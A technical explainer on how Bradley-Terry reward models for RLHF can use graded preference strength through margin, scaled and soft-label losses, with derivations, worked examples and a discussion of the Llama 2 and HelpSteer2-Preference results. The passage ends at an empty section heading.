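# Graded preference strength in Bradley-Terry reward models: margins, scaled losses and soft labels

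## What is a graded preference, and what does standard reward-model training do with it?

A graded preference is a judgment of which of two responses to a prompt is better and by how much. Companies that build language models collect these judgments from paid annotators for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that adjusts a model towards the outputs people prefer. The grade is an ordered label, such as "slightly better" or "much better", that represents preference strength, the difference in quality between the two responses. Standard reward-model training uses only which response is better and discards the grade. Since 2023, several groups have changed the procedure to use the grade, each with a different formula.

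### Reward models and the comparisons behind them

People cannot score every output that a language model produces during training, so RLHF uses a reward model instead. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected human choices between responses, fitted a reward model to those choices, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's outputs. These three steps are still the core of RLHF. Their reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a number.

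A developer who only wants the best of several sampled responses needs only a ranking, but reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Ziegler and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty, β log(π/ρ), which grows as the tuned model π departs from the original model ρ. The optimal π under this objective multiplies the original odds of response A against response B by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). With β = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. A reward model that has the order right but the gap wrong will therefore produce a language model that favours A too weakly or too strongly.

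Annotators compare responses because scoring them one at a time works badly. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. They also found that, on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

Suppose an annotator enters the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and gets two responses. Response A explains that starch recrystallises fastest at temperatures a little above freezing, and recommends the freezer instead. Response B attributes staling to dry air, which is at best a minor cause, and recommends nothing. The annotator picks A and, when asked how much better it is, marks "better".

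*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on the model family of that name, describes one such procedure. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two different model variants, and graded the choice on four levels. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, combines direction and grade in a single question. Annotators picked one of six options, coded from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better) with no zero. A seventh option, "neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

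| | Llama 2 | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest grade | significantly better | much better (−3 or 3) |
| | better | better (−2 or 2) |
| | slightly better | slightly better (−1 or 1) |
| Weakest grade | negligibly better / unsure | no such option |
| Way to reject the pair | none described | neither response is valid (−100) |

Neither scale has an option for a tie. Wang and colleagues left it out deliberately to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look more closely at small differences. The lowest level in Llama 2 partly serves as a tie, although the annotator still has to choose a winner.

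Usually three to five people annotate each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues turn their annotations into one overall grade by averaging the three most similar and rounding to the nearest whole number. They drop tasks where those three annotations differ by more than two points (10% of tasks) and samples whose average rounds to zero (22%), which leaves 7,118 pairs.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the plain loss

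The usual way to get from choices to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from a positive strength s for each item and lets a judge prefer A to B with probability s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a reward, s = exp(r), and divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)):

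P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single reward has no meaning by itself. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) writes the model as log(p/(1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B), where p is the probability that A wins. The gap between two rewards is therefore the log-odds of A winning. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of log 4 means odds of four to one.

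*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the same formula from a model of the annotator. Each response has a fixed utility for that person, random Gumbel noise is added to each utility at the moment of judging, and the person picks the response with the higher result. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so with unit-scale noise, the chance of picking A is σ of the difference in utility.

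Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. For n independent choices, with Δ now running from the rejected response up to the chosen one, that probability is the product of the n values σ(Δ). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns maximising into minimising. Each pair then contributes the plain Bradley-Terry loss:

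L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this is "logistic regression on reward differences". The derivative with respect to the gap is short:

dL/dΔ = −e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = −σ(−Δ)

Its size equals the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the choice the annotator did not make.

| Gap Δ | P(chosen wins) = σ(Δ) | Loss | Gradient −σ(−Δ) |
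|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | −0.88 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect training, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls a form of implicit hard-example mining. The gradient's size is 0.50 at a score gap of zero and rises to 0.88 at a gap of −2, where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The paper is therefore slightly off when it says that pairs with similar scores have the largest gradients.

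### Where the size of the gap comes from

The gradient is negative at every gap size, so if a developer kept training on one pair with one label, the gap would grow without limit. If some votes favor the other response, the gap settles at a finite value.

Say 100 annotators compare the two bread answers and 80 of them prefer A. More generally, let a share p prefer A. The average loss over all the votes is

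−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

and its derivative is −p σ(−Δ) + (1 − p) σ(Δ), which simplifies to σ(Δ) − p. The minimum lies where σ(Δ) = p, so the fitted gap is log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.8 that is log 4, or 1.39. The gradient table confirms the balance: at a gap of 1.39 each of the 80 votes for A pulls the gap up with a force of 0.2, each of the 20 votes for B pulls it down with a force of 0.8, and both sides come to 16.

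Agreement of 60% gives a reward gap of 0.41, 90% gives 2.20 and 99% gives 4.60. So the plain loss already produces gaps of different sizes, but they depend on how often people agree, not on the grades.

Most preference datasets have fewer than 100 votes per pair, and HelpSteer2-Preference has only one merged label per pair. The derivation still applies loosely, because a neural network gives similar gaps to similar pairs, so p becomes the share of wins among similar pairs. The fitted gap therefore also depends on who voted and how the developer combined the votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons recover only a single score whose odds ratios summarise the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss, not a neutral "human preference".

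Filtering can remove much of the disagreement before training starts. Under the rules of Wang and colleagues, retained annotators can be at most two points apart, so if two of them name opposite winners, one must have said 1 and the other −1. The three retained scores then average to 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to zero, and the pair is dropped. The retained annotators therefore agree on the winner in every surviving pair. Under the plain loss, a two-to-one split would give a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69, but the filter removes all such pairs.

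### What disappears with the grade

To use the plain loss, a developer first turns each graded judgment into a chosen response and a rejected one. Touvron and colleagues describe this conversion for Llama 2, and Lambert calls it the most common practice. He gives the example of early RLHF work in which developers collected answers on an eight-point scale and reduced them to a binary signal before training the reward model.

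After the conversion, grades of "slightly better" and "much better" for the bread answer produce the same record, which contains the prompt, A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. The loss and gradient are therefore the same for both grades at every gap (0.69 and −0.50 at a gap of zero). The figures of Wang and colleagues imply that about 43% of the pairs with an overall winner were graded "slightly better" and about 57% had a stronger grade, but the plain loss treats both groups alike.

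The damage is worst when the share of people who prefer an answer doesn't match how strongly they prefer it. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly everyone would choose the clean answer and call it slightly better. At 99% agreement, the fitted gap is 4.60. If 60% of people prefer a warm answer to a blunt one for the same personal question, and most people on either side call their choice much better, the fitted gap is 0.41. The typical grades would give the second pair the larger gap.

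Higher preference grades often go with higher agreement among annotators. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators agree more often on clearly distinct responses. On Meta's helpfulness test set, their helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's choice in 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of pairs at the lowest level. Meta had trained that model with a grade-dependent margin, so these are not results for the plain loss. Where grade and agreement rise together, a reward model trained only on the votes still gets part of the information in the grade.

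There is also some evidence that grades reflect more than an annotator's mood. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the grade correlates at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. This somewhat overstates how informative the grades are, because the annotators scored both responses just before comparing them. It is more telling that Wang and colleagues still found a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score, since this shows that a comparison can pick up differences that a five-point score misses.

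### Three ways to put the grade back

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three published modifications of the plain loss. The grade is written k, for example 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The developer chooses the margin m(k), the loss weight w(k) and the soft label p(k) by hand.

- Margin loss, from Llama 2: −log σ(Δ − m(k))
- Scaled loss, from HelpSteer2-Preference: −w(k) log σ(Δ)
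- Soft-label loss, from Apple's 2024 language models: −p(k) log σ(Δ) − (1 − p(k)) log σ(−Δ)

Lambert writes that developers have used the magnitude of preferences to improve training, but that this "has not converged as a standard practice". He adds that Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements with scale. The plain loss on chosen and rejected pairs is still used, for instance in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a study of how to weight training data from different sources. Terminology also varies. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10 depending on how far apart the two responses are in quality. This is a scaled loss, but the paper calls the multiplier a "margin".

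## How does a margin inside the loss encode preference strength?

The margin loss subtracts a number from the reward gap before the logistic function turns the gap into a probability. That number grows with the grade, so a reward model has to separate a "significantly better" pair by more than a "slightly better" pair to reach the same loss. Touvron and colleagues added it for Llama 2 because their annotators had already graded every pair. They wanted the reward model to "assign more discrepant scores to the generations that have more differences". The formula is

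L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ − m(k)) = log(1 + e^(m(k) − Δ))

Meta tried two sets of values for m(k). In the larger set, m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". If an annotator marks the freezer answer about stale bread as "better", that pair gets a margin of 2. The margin is used only during training, so the finished reward model can score answers without a grade.

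### A shifted loss curve

Subtracting m moves the whole loss curve m units to the right. The derivative moves with it:

dL/dΔ = −σ(m − Δ)

A plain pair has a gradient of −0.50 at a gap of 0. A pair with m = 3 has the same gradient at a gap of 3, where the plain pair's gradient is close to 0.

| Gap Δ | Gradient size, m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
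| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The margin matters most for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The gradient's size can't exceed 1 and is already close to 1 for a badly misranked pair, so a margin can't increase it much. At a gap of −2, a margin of 3 multiplies the gradient by 1.1. The factor is 1.9 at a gap of 0 and 10.5 at a gap of 3, and it approaches e³, about 20, for very large gaps. A weight on the loss would multiply the gradient by the same factor at every gap.

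The margin loss keeps falling after the reward gap Δ passes the margin m. It is 0.69 at Δ = m, and with m = 3 it falls to 0.13 at a gap of 5 and 0.02 at a gap of 7. It never reaches zero, and if all the votes on a pair agree, the best gap is still infinite, as it is under the plain loss. The margin loss is a smooth version of the hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), whose value and gradient are both zero once the gap exceeds m. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), like some other descriptions, makes the margin sound like a hard constraint when it says the term is added "to ensure a minimum gap" between the two rewards, but the formula doesn't guarantee one.

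*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing margins automatically, better describes the loss as encouraging the gap to exceed the margin. The gradient's size stays at 0.5 or more until the gap exceeds the margin.

### The gap that a margin produces

When annotators disagree, the fitted gap is finite and the effect of the margin has an exact formula. Suppose again that a share p of annotators prefers bread answer A to answer B, and that all of them give the same grade, so every vote carries the same m. Let Δ be r(A) − r(B). A vote for B treats B as the chosen response, so its gap is −Δ. The average loss is

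−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m)

At the minimum, the votes for A and the votes for B exert equal and opposite gradients:

p σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) σ(m + Δ)

Write q = p/(1 − p) for the odds of A and expand the two logistic functions. The result is a quadratic equation in e^Δ:

e^(2Δ) − (q − 1) e^m e^Δ − q = 0

Its positive root gives the fitted gap:

Δ = log( [(q − 1) e^m + √((q − 1)² e^(2m) + 4q)] / 2 )

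When m = 0, the square root equals q + 1 and the formula reduces to Δ = log q, the result without a margin. For p = 0.8 (q = 4), the gap rises from 1.39 at m = 0 to 2.15 at m = 1 and 4.10 at m = 3. The table lists fitted gaps for several levels of agreement, with σ(Δ) in brackets.

| Share preferring A | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 60% | 0.41 (60%) | 0.73 (68%) | 2.32 (91%) |
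| 80% | 1.39 (80%) | 2.15 (90%) | 4.10 (98%) |
| 99% | 4.60 (99%) | 5.59 (99.6%) | 7.58 (99.95%) |

With a margin, σ(Δ) no longer estimates the share of annotators who prefer A. When 80% of annotators prefer A and m is 3, σ(Δ) is 98%. A developer who knew the margin could calculate the true odds, q = (1 + e^(Δ − m))/(1 + e^(−Δ − m)), but a new pair of responses has no grade, and therefore no m to use in the formula.

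For large m and a clear majority, the fitted gap is close to m + log(q − 1), where q is the ratio of majority to minority votes. The margin widens the gap when there is a majority, but an even split gives a gap of zero whatever the margin. The gap reaches m only if at least about two thirds of the votes agree (64% for m = 1). With 60% agreement and a margin of 3, the gap settles at 2.32, below the minimum that the margin is supposed to set.

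In reinforcement learning, a larger reward gap shifts the odds further towards the better answer. With the penalty strength β set to 1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies those odds by 4, and a gap of 4.10 multiplies them by 60. No single β can undo the margin's effect, because raising β shrinks all gaps by the same factor, while a margin of 3 makes the gap 5.7 times as large at 60% agreement, 3.0 times at 80% and 1.7 times at 99%.

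The margin inflates the gaps but doesn't put these two pairs in the order of their grades, which might have justified the inflation. Under the plain loss, the pair that differs only by a spelling mistake has a gap of 4.60, while the pair of warm and blunt answers, which has the stronger grade, has a gap of 0.41. With margins of 1 and 3 respectively, the gaps are 5.59 and 2.32. The ratio falls from about 11 to 2.4, but the spelling pair still has the larger gap.

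A strongly held minority view fares worse. Suppose 80% prefer A slightly (m = 1) and 20% prefer B strongly (m = 3). The gradients balance when 0.8 σ(1 − Δ) = 0.2 σ(3 + Δ), which gives a gap of 2.11 in favour of A, compared with 1.39 under the plain loss. Adding the grades has moved the reward model further from the people with the stronger preference. Their votes go against the model's ranking, so the gradient on each is already close to its maximum of 1, and a bigger margin can hardly increase it. The gradient on each majority vote is much smaller, so even a margin of 1 can increase it considerably.

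Afsharrad and colleagues object that m(k) is not based on a model of human grading, although statistical models of comparisons that allow ties contain a term of this form.

### What Llama 2's ablation found

Touvron and colleagues tested the margin on their helpfulness reward model. They trained it with no margin, with small margins and with large margins, and measured how often each version ranked the annotator's choice higher on Meta's helpfulness test set.

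| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin, m(k) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margin, m(k) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy without margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

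The overall gain is about half a point. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches, so the test set had roughly 14,000 pairs at most. For an accuracy near 63%, that implies a standard error of at least 0.4 points. All three versions were tested on the same pairs, which makes the differences between them more precise than the individual accuracies, but the ablation has no error bars or repeated training runs. The gain of 1.3 to 1.6 points on "significantly better" pairs is the most convincing result in the table, since both sets of margins produce it and the loss gives those pairs its largest margin.

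Tripling the margins adds almost nothing. The large set is ahead of the small one by 0.1 to 0.3 points on the top three grades but behind it by 0.7 on the least distinct pairs, where it also falls 0.2 points below the version without a margin. Touvron and colleagues describe this as a regression on similar samples, though the 0.2-point drop could easily be noise. If the drop is real, its cause is indirect, because pairs at the lowest grade have m = 0 in both sets and their own loss function never changes. The likely cause is that all pairs train the same network, and larger margins give strong pairs a larger share of every update. A "significantly better" pair with m = 3 has a gradient of at least 0.50 until its gap reaches 3, while the gradient of an "unsure" pair starts at 0.50 and shrinks as soon as the model ranks the pair correctly.

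The simple mean of the four baseline accuracies is 65.1%, well above the reported average of 62.5%, so the test set must contain more pairs with weak grades than with strong ones. The weak grades therefore count for more in the average, which is why the large margins can give the highest accuracy on three of the four grades but not overall.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on distinct responses matters most for improving the chat model, which would justify some loss of accuracy on near-ties. Their data collection weakens this argument slightly. As the chat model improved, both responses in a pair were more often good, the share of "negligibly better" pairs rose sharply from batch to batch, and the share of "significantly better" pairs, where the margin helped most, fell.

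The ablation also lacks a control in which every pair has the same margin regardless of its grade. Without that control, we can't tell whether the half-point gain comes from the information in the grades or just from a loss that keeps widening the score gap on correctly ranked pairs for longer.

Touvron and colleagues also plotted the reward scores on the test set. Adding a margin split the scores into a high group and a low group, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. One would expect this if the model has to keep many pairs three or more units apart while giving each response a single score. The easiest way to do that is to move good answers to one end of the scale and bad answers to the other. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, which they used, can be sensitive to this change in the reward distribution, and they recommended work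 on reward calibration.

The size of the gap between rewards didn't matter much for most of Llama 2's development. Up to the fourth of its five rounds of RLHF, Meta used only rejection sampling, which generates several answers and trains the chat model on the one with the highest reward. Meta added PPO after the fourth round.

Meta asked annotators to rate single answers on a seven-point scale, with three reviews per answer. Touvron and colleagues call their reward models well calibrated because the rewards followed these ratings. This is compatible with the loss of calibration, because the match shows only that better answers get higher scores on average. That can be true even if σ(Δ) is 98% for a pair on which only 80% of people agree.

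### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

A year later, Meta removed the margin term but otherwise kept Llama 2's training objective. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the margin's benefit shrank or vanished.

The explanation is plausible because a reward model trained on more comparisons can estimate agreement more accurately, and so recover more of the grade's information from the votes alone.

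Changes in the data may also have contributed. Llama 3's annotators still graded their choices on four levels, but Meta used these grades to filter the data and trained only on pairs with the top two grades. This removed the near-ties that the margin was meant to distinguish from strong pairs. Llama 2's large set would have given the remaining pairs margins of 3 and 2, and its small set would have given them 1 and 2/3.

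Some of the new data also had no obvious margin. After choosing and grading, annotators could edit the better response, which ranked the edited response above the chosen one and the chosen above the rejected. The grade describes only the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so Meta would have had to invent a margin for the edited one. Meta also didn't use the size of the reward gap to train Llama 3's language model. It used the reward model to select the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers and to help filter data, then tuned the language model directly on preference pairs. In those uses, a margin could have helped only by improving the reward model's ranking.

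Llama 3 is therefore decent evidence that a large developer with plenty of data can do without the margin, but weaker evidence about small datasets or data that still contains every grade.

### Margins from rating scores

Many datasets have a separate rating for each response but no grade for the comparison. The margin can then be the difference between the two ratings. In Lambert's example, the chosen response has a score of 5 and the rejected one has a score of 2, so m = 3.

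The loss subtracts m from a gap measured in log-odds, but a rating point has no fixed value in log-odds. On a ten-point scale, two ratings can differ by 9, and using that difference as the margin would give a fitted gap of 10.1 at 80% agreement. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduces a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4 and a reward model, UltraRM, trained on several datasets with different scoring scales. To keep training stable, UltraRM's developers rescaled the margins to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible margin is therefore 1, as in Llama 2's small set.

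UltraFeedback sets m to 0 for datasets with rankings but no scores. A zero margin in UltraRM's training data can therefore mean either that the two responses are nearly equal, as it does in Llama 2, or that nobody measured the difference between them, however large it was. The training set had about 750,000 pairs, fewer than half of them from the UltraFeedback dataset.

### Margins estimated by a model

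When a dataset lacks grades of preference strength, a model can supply them. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first used GPT-4 to sort pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset into four levels much like Llama 2's. Training a reward model with the resulting margins raised its score from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded, and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's own test set. These gains of 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points are about the size of Meta's.

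They then replaced the grades with the reward model's own confidence. At each training step, the method computes the average reward gap μ over a batch of 128 pairs. A pair whose gap is below μ gets the margin loss with m = μ, and any other pair gets the plain loss. If μ is 2 and training treats it as a constant, a pair just below the average has a gradient of 0.50 and a pair just above it has one of 0.12. The gradient shrinks as the gap grows, so pairs below the average get much stronger updates than the rest.

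The method does not seem to estimate preference strength, although Qin and colleagues present it as a way to estimate preference differences without detailed human labels. All pairs with a below-average gap get the same margin, and a gap may be small because the responses are similar, because the model is wrong, or because the label is wrong. The method uses no information beyond the original binary choices, so any improvement in accuracy must come from how the loss weights the pairs. Llama 2's ablation leaves open the same possibility.

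Accuracy rose for all five models on all six preference datasets that Qin and colleagues tried, but by widely different amounts. On the Helpful and Harmless data, the smallest model, Pythia-410M, gained 6.3 points from a low baseline of 58.9%, while the largest, Llama-7B-chat, gained 0.3. Averaged over the six datasets, they gained 2.1 and 0.4 points respectively. The gains of the models in between don't follow a smooth trend, and some of the test sets are small. One has 952 pairs, so a one-point gain is about ten pairs. Qin and colleagues suggest that the benefit may level off in larger models. The remark in the Llama 3 paper was about more data, not larger models, but the two observations are consistent.

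Li and colleagues deliberately reverse Llama 2's rule. Their margin is larger when two responses are similar in meaning and the model's predicted gap is small, and smaller when the predicted gap is already large. They compare each chosen response with all the rejected responses in the batch. Each comparison gets a score that combines the similarity of the two texts with 1 − σ(Δ), and the margin is a weighted sum of these scores. The weights come from optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points so that the total score is as low as possible. Li and colleagues criticise Llama 2's fixed margins because they need extra annotation and may miss finer differences between responses.

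Llama 2's rule sets a large margin when people see a big difference between two answers, whereas the rule in *APLOT* sets one when the model has difficulty distinguishing them. Both rules can raise accuracy, because accuracy depends only on how many pairs are ranked in the right order. But they have opposite effects on the size of the reward gap, and only Llama 2's rule is meant to make the gap follow preference strength. The *APLOT* rule would favour a large margin for the spelling mistake, since the two answers are almost identical.

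Results for margins on strong preferences are mixed too. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates preference strength from the data instead of asking annotators for it. On the subset with the strongest preferences, a margin alone brought only minor improvements, which the paper attributes to differences that were already large. Adding a margin to all the data helped more. Llama 2's biggest gain was on the strongest pairs, but Meta trained on every grade and reported accuracy for each, whereas the minor improvements here came from training on the strong subset. The findings are compatible if a margin helps mainly by changing the balance between strong and weak pairs, because a subset with only strong pairs has no weak pairs to balance against.

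Accurate margins also don't guarantee the best outcome. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adds margins to direct preference optimization, which tunes a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It infers the margins from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of chat answers, one version of the method won 14.2% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 12.4% for a model given the ground-truth margins. A version that chose its comparisons differently did worse than the model with ground-truth margins. The paper suggests that this version may have learned to classify weak preferences correctly at the expense of strong ones, and may have fitted noise in the weak ones. Llama 2's large margins seem to have had the opposite effect, improving accuracy on strong preferences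 at the expense of weak ones.

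## How does multiplying the loss encode preference strength?

The scaled loss multiplies the plain Bradley-Terry loss by a weight that grows with the grade. Wang and colleagues introduced it with HelpSteer2-Preference as an alternative to Llama 2's margin:

L(Δ) = −w(k) log σ(Δ)

The weight w(k) is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". It scales the gradient, −w(k) σ(−Δ), so when the reward gap Δ is zero, the gradient's size is 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, respectively.

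Wang and colleagues interpret the weight in two ways. A "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times in the training set, and the reward model makes a larger update from responses that people know to be very different. Both interpretations give the same total loss, because adding a pair's loss three times is the same as multiplying it by 3. They differ slightly in practice. A weight of 3 produces one larger update, while three copies scattered through the training data produce three updates, and the model has already learned from the first copy before it trains on the second.

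Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change which rewards minimise the loss, so only the ratios between the weights matter. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 43% of the pairs with a winner are graded "slightly better". With weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the three grades, these pairs carry only 20% to 27% of the total weight, depending on how the other pairs split between the two stronger grades.

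The scaled loss has no target for the gap. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage over the margin loss, which they say assumes that the gap should be at least as large as the margin.

### A vote in which strong preferences count more

Suppose several annotators compare the two bread answers and disagree. Let W(A) be the sum of the weights of all votes for A, let W(B) be the same sum for B, and let Δ be r(A) − r(B). The total loss is

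−W(A) log σ(Δ) − W(B) log σ(−Δ)

and its derivative is −W(A) σ(−Δ) + W(B) σ(Δ). This is zero where σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) = W(A)/W(B). The left side equals e^Δ, so

Δ = log( W(A) / W(B) )

The scaled loss therefore fits the log-odds of a vote in which each annotator counts w(k) times.

If three annotators call A slightly better and one calls B much better, the plain loss weights their votes equally and gives a reward gap of log 3, or 1.10, in favour of A. The scaled loss gives the strong vote a weight of 3, so the two sides balance and the gap is 0. The margin loss, with margins of 1 and 3, gives a gap of 1.71. Compared with the plain loss, the scaled loss moves the reward model towards the annotator with the strong preference, and the margin loss moves it away. The same happens when 80% of people slightly prefer A and 20% strongly prefer B, where the gap is 1.39 under the plain loss, 2.11 under the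 margin loss and 0.29 under the scaled loss.

If everyone gives the same grade, however, the weight cancels. Let p again be the share of votes for A, and let w̄(A) and w̄(B) be the average weights of the votes for A and for B. The formula then becomes

Δ = log( p / (1 − p) ) + log( w̄(A) / w̄(B) )

The first term is the plain-loss result. The second is zero whenever the two sides feel equally strongly, and with weights from 1 to 3 its size never exceeds log 3. For the pair of answers that differ only by a spelling mistake, the gap stays at 4.60. For the warm and blunt answers, where people on both sides say "much better", it stays at 0.41. The scaled loss still gives the spelling pair the larger gap because the grade only affects how much one side counts relative to the other.

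HelpSteer2-Preference has one merged grade per pair, so the disagreements are between pairs. For example, a reward model might be able to recognise which response is longer in each of four pairs but not tell the pairs apart in any other way. If the longer response is slightly better in three pairs and much worse in the fourth, minimising the plain loss teaches the model to prefer longer responses, while under the scaled loss length has no effect on the reward. A real network can recognise far more than length, but it shares its parameters across all pairs, so the loss weights determine which pairs it fits best when it can't fit them all.

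### Eight cases

Wang and colleagues compared the losses by calculating them for four gaps and two grades. The gradients in the last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Gap Δ | Grade | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Margin gradient size | Scaled gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
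| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The margin loss (2.48) and the scaled loss (2.36) have about the same average over the eight cases, but a larger share of the scaled loss comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly. At a gap of −3 and grade 3, where the model strongly prefers the response that people strongly rejected, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. On correctly ranked pairs, the scaled loss stays below 1.

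When the gap is 1 and the grade is 3, the model has the order right, yet the margin loss is 2.13. Wang and colleagues argue that such a high loss could make the model "optimize away from the correct predictions". The pair itself can't cause this, because the margin loss always falls as the gap grows, so training on a correctly ranked pair always widens its gap. The margin and scaled losses also differ much less here than their values suggest, because training follows the gradient, and the gradient magnitudes are 0.88 and 0.81.

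A weaker version of the argument holds. All pairs train the same network, so a large gradient on a correctly ranked pair competes with the gradients on wrongly ranked pairs. Summed over the eight cases, wrongly ranked pairs receive 84% of the gradient under both the plain and scaled losses, but 66% under the margin loss. Scaling thus keeps the plain loss's emphasis on mistakes while redistributing it between grades, whereas a margin shifts some of the gradient to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

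### When a margin acts like a weight

For large gaps, the two modifications turn out to be nearly the same. When x is small, log(1 + x) is close to x. If Δ is well above m, then

log(1 + e^(m − Δ)) ≈ e^(m − Δ) = e^m · e^(−Δ) ≈ e^m · log(1 + e^(−Δ))

The last expression is the plain loss multiplied by e^m. On pairs that the model fits well, a margin of 1 therefore acts like a weight of 2.7, a margin of 2 like 7.4, and a margin of 3 like about 20. The multiplier approaches these values gradually as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, a margin of 3 multiplies the plain gradient by 17.8.

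On badly wrong pairs the equivalence breaks down, because no margin can push the gradient above 1, while a weight of 3 raises the limit to 3. For a "much better" pair, the two gradients are equal at

Δ = log( (w − 1) / (1 − w e^(−m)) )

which is 0.85 when w and m are both 3. Below that gap the weight produces the larger update, and above it the margin does.

Conversely, a weight of w behaves like a margin of log w on well-fitted pairs, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to margins of 0, 0.69 and 1.10. The scaled loss of Wang and colleagues is therefore much weaker on those pairs than a margin loss with margins of 1, 2 and 3. Their test used the same numbers in both losses, so it compared different strengths as well as different formulas.

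### Weights of 1, 3 and 10

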